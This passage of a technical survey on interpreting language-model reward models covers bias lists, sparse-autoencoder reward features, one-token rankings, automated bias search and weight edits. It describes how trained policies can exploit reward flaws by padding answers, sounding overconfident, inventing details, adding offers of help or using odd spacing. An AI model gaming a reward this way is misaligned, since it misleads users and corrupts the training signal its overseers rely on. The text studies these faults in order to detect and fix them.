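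One of the six suspected patterns is that the reward model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, while another is that it sometimes favours extra bulk that adds little new information. The list also includes both firmer wording and expressions of uncertainty. Both patterns in each pair may hold on different prompts, but the list does not give the conditions. An engineer could not tell from it whether padding would raise the score of an answer to a medical question.

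Averages also hide such conditions. Suppose that a refusal adds 2 to the reward on half of all prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half. Its average treatment effect is zero, so it would look unimportant. But a policy can condition on the prompt, and if it refuses only where refusal raises the reward, it gains 1 per prompt on average. For the same reason, a small average effect of length would not rule out padding as an exploit.

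Dropping subject-specific statements shortens the list, but some faults are also subject-specific. On RewardHackBench, a reward model called GRM-Llama-3.2 always scored good legal answers above those with one kind of broken reasoning, but it scored them above answers that lacked appropriate caveats only 21 percent of the time. A statement like "favours legal answers without caveats" could easily have been among those dropped.

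The merging step is another weak point. A proposal passes the add-and-remove test for only one pair of responses. When a language model merges it with others under a more general description, that description is a new claim and needs its own test. The double-rewrite method would suit this well, since it can take a phrase such as "repeats details from the user's message" as its attribute and estimate the effect on thousands of new responses. It would also be cheap, as Reber and colleagues paid about \$60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

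Jiang and colleagues kept more local detail by pairing their global rankings with examples. They searched for the comparison whose own ranking of attributes best matched the global one. They found the dog-fight example this way, and it happened to contain a surprise, but searching for the most typical comparison will generally steer readers away from rare faults.

Some behaviours are lost before the merging step because the sample contains no examples of them. If a pattern affects 1 percent of pairs, the chance of missing it is 61 percent with a sample of 50 and 37 percent with a sample of 100. The effective sample for the six patterns was smaller than 50, because only pairs where the reward model disagreed with people counted. If the model agreed with people three quarters of the time, about a dozen pairs were left.

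The explainer is also limited to differences between the responses it sees, so it will miss a behaviour that a policy could learn but that no existing language model displays. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine suspected biases. They found that a leading reward model favoured made-up content and redundant spacing, which few people would have put on a list of attributes.

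### Whether policies exploit the patterns

Jiang and colleagues, Reber and colleagues, and He and colleagues did not train a policy to see whether it would exploit what they had found in the reward model. Reber and colleagues say that the link between their estimates and a trained model's behaviour is unclear.

The closest evidence comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), whose paper *BiasReducer* shares two authors with *RewardExplainer*. They trained two small language models on RM-Mistral's scores using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results.

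| Policy | Training reward | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | RM-Mistral | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | RM-Mistral, edited | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | RM-Mistral | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | RM-Mistral, edited | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The researchers made the edited version by reducing the original reward model's dependence on attributes such as length and confidence. Qwen became much wordier when trained on the original reward but only slightly wordier when trained on the edited one, which fits the first of the six patterns. Llama hardly became wordier. The researchers chose the attributes in advance rather than taking them from RewardExplainer's list, and verbosity was already a familiar problem. Nobody has checked whether policies trained on RM-Mistral also learn to repeat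 the user's details or add precise-looking uncertainty.

A policy may show only a weak form of a strong preference in its reward model. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes reward models trained to favour a particular kind of response whenever a document contained a trigger. The trained policies showed only about 17 to 23 percent of the preference measured in the reward models. GRPO and similar methods usually penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much of the reward model's bias the policy learns. The fraction would presumably be higher with a weaker penalty, so an explanation of the reward alone is not enough to predict it.

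Removing a listed pattern can also bring out another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model on a reward that penalized length. The model's answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A list that treated length and confidence as separate items would not have predicted this.

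Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a reward model has lost a bias or the pressure has moved to a different one, even if the true reward of every response is known. RewardHackBench is such a set, so FsfairX's rise to 77.8 percent could reflect either. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different policies on the corrected reward and measuring how their length, confidence and sycophancy change. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone.

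## Language reward models described by features, tokens and tested hypotheses

Rewriting tests one attribute at a time, so describing a whole reward model requires combining many separate results. Another approach is to build a reward model whose score is a sum of parts with readable names. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a model, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*.

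### A reward as a weighted sum of features

A language model represents the text it has read so far as a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, which is hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the hidden state $x$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

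TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. Only a few entries can describe any one text, so each entry tends to specialise in a recognisable kind of content. Researchers call these entries features.

Zhang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 50 million passages, using hidden states from halfway up a Llama 3 language model at the end of each sentence. For the model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the lower half on human preferences together with one weight $w_i$ per feature. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

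$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where the features come from the last token of the response. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Like the trees learned for the jet, this formula is exact for every input, because it is the last step of the reward model and not a surrogate. But it has 65,536 terms, and a network with 4 billion parameters computes the features. Nobody could read the whole formula, so in practice a person would read it one response at a time, as a list of up to 192 contributions $z_i w_i$, which is a local explanation.

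Making the reward model readable did not obviously reduce its accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. It did slightly worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and factuality (68.5 against 69.7). When Zhang and colleagues started from a random encoder of the same size, the overall score dropped to 68.4, so the features helped. They did not test an ordinary reward head on the same half of the language model, which would have been the cleanest way to measure how readability affected accuracy.

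They also tested the effect of changing a weight. They found the feature most associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the benchmark again. Good answers to safety prompts clearly gained reward, while the scores of all the other responses hardly changed. The formula guarantees part of this result. Changing a weight by $\delta$ changes a response's score by exactly $\delta z_i$, so a response without the feature keeps the same score. The test also shows that the feature was active mostly on good answers to safety prompts. But the other responses included both bad answers to safety prompts and answers on every other subject, so a rise among the bad answers could have been hard to see.

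### What the labels leave out

GPT-4o labeled each feature after reading some of the texts that activated it. The table shows four features, each with one or two of those texts.

| Label | Weight | Text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A calculation that ends with its answer in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
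| Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +0.00035 | Two solutions, one giving 2,496 joules and one 2,508 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about tourists in a bar |

Few people would object to a positive weight on ethical considerations, but a policy could probably collect some of that reward by ending every answer with an offer of further help, whatever its content. The risk is greater because SARM takes its features from the very end of the response.

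The two energy calculations appear to give different answers to the same problem about heating water, so at least one is wrong. The feature adds reward to both. Its label is accurate, since both texts contain numerical problem-solving, but a reader could easily take the label to mean that the reward model favours correct calculations.

The weights can also be misleading, because a small weight can matter a great deal if its feature can become very active, as with the small reward for speed in Reacher. Someone auditing SARM would do better to rank features by their largest contribution to any response than by weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have no clear meaning.

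Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied a sparse autoencoder to finished reward models instead of building it in. To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over the preferred responses in a safety dataset ($h_i^+$) and over the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

Here $C$ is the average total activity of a feature. It stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores, so a rare fault will also tend to rank low. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the highest rating. GPT-4o's ratings seem reasonable, since they matched those of human annotators for over 80 percent of 500 random features.

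GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score was 0.59, so by the formula it was at least 3.9 times as active in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones. This is puzzling because anyone who had only the label would have guessed that the feature lowered the reward. Perhaps the feature responds to refusals, which often mention the material being refused.

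Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features together by using them to choose which training data to corrupt. They reversed the preference labels on 5 percent of the pairs and trained a new reward model with 1 billion parameters.

| Pairs reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

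The features evidently pick out the data from which a reward model learns about safety. In a second test, removing the 4 percent of pairs that the features ranked lowest raised the safety score to 94.2. It is less clear whether this requires an autoencoder, because Shi and colleagues did not compare it with asking GPT-4o to choose the pairs.

Riggs and Brinkmann raised similar doubts in an earlier project, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). After training autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with 7 billion parameters, they said that they had not found all the features relevant to the reward, and that it wasn't obvious how the method compared with looking at what the reward model scores highly and trying to understand why.

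### Scoring every one-token answer

Researchers can find everything a reward model scores highly when the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and those based on Gemma scored about 256,000.

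Two reward models from the same developer scored tokens quite differently. The smaller one, based on Gemma, gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, but also to "pathologist". The larger one, based on Llama, gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code, though the word "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score shown.

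Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups score badly because they often appear in the unsafe responses that people reject. If so, each of these words is a spurious feature. A policy trained on such a reward might learn to avoid mentioning these groups even when doing so would be appropriate.

They also compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The average Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.29 between the human ranking and a reward model's, and 0.55 between two reward models' rankings. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but had an average rank of 6,591 among the reward models. This gap is very large, although the website's visitors are not a representative sample.

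Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. An explanation of one reward model therefore may not apply to another, even if both do well on the same benchmark. Part of the difference seems to come from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base gave more similar rankings, even after controlling for their positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), used controlled training runs to reach the conclusion in its title.

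The rankings also depend on the prompt. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both prompts, so the order did not simply reverse. This could be worth following up, because a policy could use a non-committal answer almost anywhere if it scores well on opposite questions.

### Why the extremes matter more than the average

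The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an exploit that the reward model scores above everything else. The chance that the program selects an exploit is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n},$$

which is 0.1 percent for a single response, about 10 percent for $n=100$ and 63 percent for $n=1{,}000$. A surrogate that missed only the exploit would therefore have excellent fidelity on ordinary responses but be wrong about most of those selected at $n=1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning can go further still, since each update makes high-scoring responses more common.

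The top of a list sorted by reward shows the answers that optimisation pushes a policy towards. An exhaustive list also includes rare answers that sampling could miss. The bottom of the list matters less here, because a policy doesn't increase its reward by producing those answers.

The reader still has to decide whether the top answers deserve their scores, which is difficult when the question has no right answer. "Sonder", for example, is odd but hardly wrong. Questions with known answers would make a clearer test, because a reward model that gave its highest score to the wrong answer to a sum would be plainly at fault.

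The bigger limitation is that the number of possible answers grows too quickly with length to score them all. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 66 billion two-token answers and 17 quadrillion three-token ones. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search in which the gradient suggests which tokens to swap. On the smaller Gemma-based reward model, the three-token answer "\*\* LIFE." scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single token, so the top single-token scores are a poor indication of how high the reward can go.

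Some of the longer results look much more like exploits. For a prompt about the worst thing ever, the search produced a string that opened with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!". The string scored 7.5 even though it named nothing bad. This kind of search can stop at an answer that scores higher than similar answers but may not be the best overall, and it often produces text that no language model would write unprompted.

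In an informal comparison, Christian and colleagues looked at which tokens trained language models were most likely to produce in answer to the same kind of question, and found mainly common words such as "The" and "A". The highest-scoring answer under a reward is therefore not necessarily the one a trained model produces, at least for its first word.

### Searching for biases in words

Readers of a ranked list must find the pattern themselves. Wang and colleagues automated that step for ordinary responses. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, on 20 topics such as debugging code and affirming a conspiracy theory. Their program gave a language model sampled responses with their rewards, and the model suggested attributes that might raise the reward. The program tested each attribute by rewriting responses with and without it, kept the most promising ones, asked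 for variations on them, and repeated the process.

To count as a bias, an attribute $A$ had to raise the reward on average while making the response worse:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat R(x,y_{A=1})-\hat R(x,y_{A=0})\bigr] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5.$$

$J(A)$ is how often another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the version with the attribute. In the final tests, three language models from different companies did the rewriting, to make it less likely that a result was due to how one model rewrites.

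The search found 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed on prompts it had not used before. One was that answers about political opinions scored higher with three spaces between words. This finding began with a typo in a sampled response, which led to the hypothesis that typos raise the reward. Typos lowered it by 0.40, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, but the judge preferred answers with them only 3 percent of the time.

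For questions about events that never happened, the reward also rose when an answer quoted a named official. Wang and colleagues then wrote their own, broader hypothesis, that the reward model favours invented details in general. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, although the judge preferred them only 16 percent of the time. A true hypothesis can therefore describe a fault too narrowly, and fixing only the false quotations would have left most of this problem in place.

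A hypothesis can also hold for only one topic. Across a broad mixture of prompts, putting an answer in list form changed the reward by 0.02 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, but for how-to questions it raised the reward by 2.30.

Whether something counts as a bias also depends on the judge. Two of the ten confirmed biases were giving steps for reporting unethical behaviour to a platform or the police, and suggesting professional help to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. Many people would call those good answers in at least some cases.

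Wang and colleagues tested what the search might miss by planting preferences in a reward model and checking whether the first round of suggestions included them. The suggestions usually included a planted preference when some sampled responses had the attribute and others lacked it, but much less often when nearly all or nearly none had it. Variations help somewhat, since they led the search from a typo to triple spaces. But like RewardExplainer, the method is weakest on behaviour that current language models don't show.

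### From the size of a bias to a forecast

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because the text involved is so unlike what language models normally write. A standard result gives some idea of when it would. If $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\hat R(x,y)/\beta\bigr).$$

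If an attribute adds $b$ to a response's reward regardless of what else the response contains, the attribute's odds rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model uses triple spaces in one response in a million, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A bonus of 0.41 for triple spaces would multiply their odds by about 60, so they would remain very rare. A bonus of 2.52 for invented details would multiply their odds by about 88 billion, so they would appear in practically every answer even if they started out equally rare. With $\beta$ at 0.02, triple spaces would also appear in practically every answer.

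Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and it can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in a sample. The calculation still shows that a forecast depends on how common the behaviour is at the start and how strong the penalty will be, as well as on the explanation. Wang and colleagues' estimates are already in units of reward, so they are easier to use in this calculation than Jiang and colleagues' flip rates.

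### Editing the weights behind a fault

If a description of a fault is right, removing the part of the reward model it refers to should reduce the fault. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues tried this on the eight reward models they tested on RewardHackBench. Each model's score is a weighted sum of the entries in its final hidden state, $\hat R = w\cdot h$, and they changed only the weights $w$.

For each kind of flaw they wanted to correct, they took pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed response above the good one. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction $v$. With a single direction, the edit is

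$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w'\cdot v = (1-\alpha)\,w\cdot v.$$

With several directions, it does the same to the space they span. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes the reward ignore the direction completely. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each reward model, using a small set of pairs reserved for this.

The edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points. Retraining on similar examples helped much less in most cases. On the other flaws, accuracy rose slightly for five reward models and fell slightly for three.

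The chosen values of $\alpha$ ran from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited reward model penalised these directions rather than just ignoring them. For RM-Mistral, with $\alpha$ at 2.50, the penalty was one and a half times as strong as the original reward. This complicates the usual interpretation that the edit works by removing an unwanted preference. It also creates a new risk, because if a direction represents missing caveats, a policy trained on the edited reward might score higher by adding too many.

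Liu and colleagues also tested whether the directions had a simple description. They estimated a style direction from the difference between long and short good answers, and they take this direction to cover polish and confidence as well as length. They then split each flaw's direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder.

| What they removed | Average change on targeted flaws |
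|---|---|
| Style direction only | −0.8 points |
| Remainder only | +5.3 points |
| The whole direction | +16.7 points |

Removing only the part with a readable name made almost no difference. The direction that worked best is described only by the examples that produced it. An engineer could use this direction to repair the reward model without being able to say what a policy would have done.

The edit changes the reward itself, so it is good evidence that these directions cause many of the wrong rankings. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because GPT-5-mini had planted most of the targeted flaws, which may not be the ones a policy would find, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on any edited reward. Fein and colleagues found that some faults of reward models are hard to fix with linear edits of this general kind.

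*BiasReducer* supplies part of the missing evidence. Liu and colleagues' edit, which kept Qwen3-4B's answers from growing much longer, also changed the reward head along directions for named attributes. So for that policy, those directions probably caused most of the extra length.

### Testing a description on selected responses

The table compares how far each description reaches.

| Description | Where it holds | How a reader could go wrong |
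|---|---|---|
| SARM's weighted sum | Every input, exactly | A label can be broader or kinder than what activates the feature |
| SAFER's features | The safety data used to find them | A label may suggest the wrong sign |
| One-token ranking | Every one-token answer to one prompt, exactly | Longer answers can score far higher |
| Wang and colleagues' biases | On average, for prompts on one topic | The wording may cover only part of the fault |
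| HARVE's directions | Flaws like those in the examples | The direction has no readable meaning |

None of these five projects checked its description by training a policy on the reward model or by applying best-of-$n$ selection. The second check would be cheap, and SARM's formula is particularly well suited to it. Suppose an engineer samples many responses and compares the ones that selection keeps with the full set. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the gain from selection divides exactly among the features:

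$$\overline{R}_{\text{kept}} - \overline{R}_{\text{all}} = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(\overline{z}_{i,\text{kept}} - \overline{z}_{i,\text{all}}\bigr),$$

where the bars are averages. If the feature labelled "ethical considerations" supplied a fifth of the gain, the engineer could read the selected responses and see whether they had become more ethical or merely ended with more offers of help. The same sum works for responses from a policy saved partway through training. It would also shorten the reading, since only the features that supply most of the gain would need a careful look.
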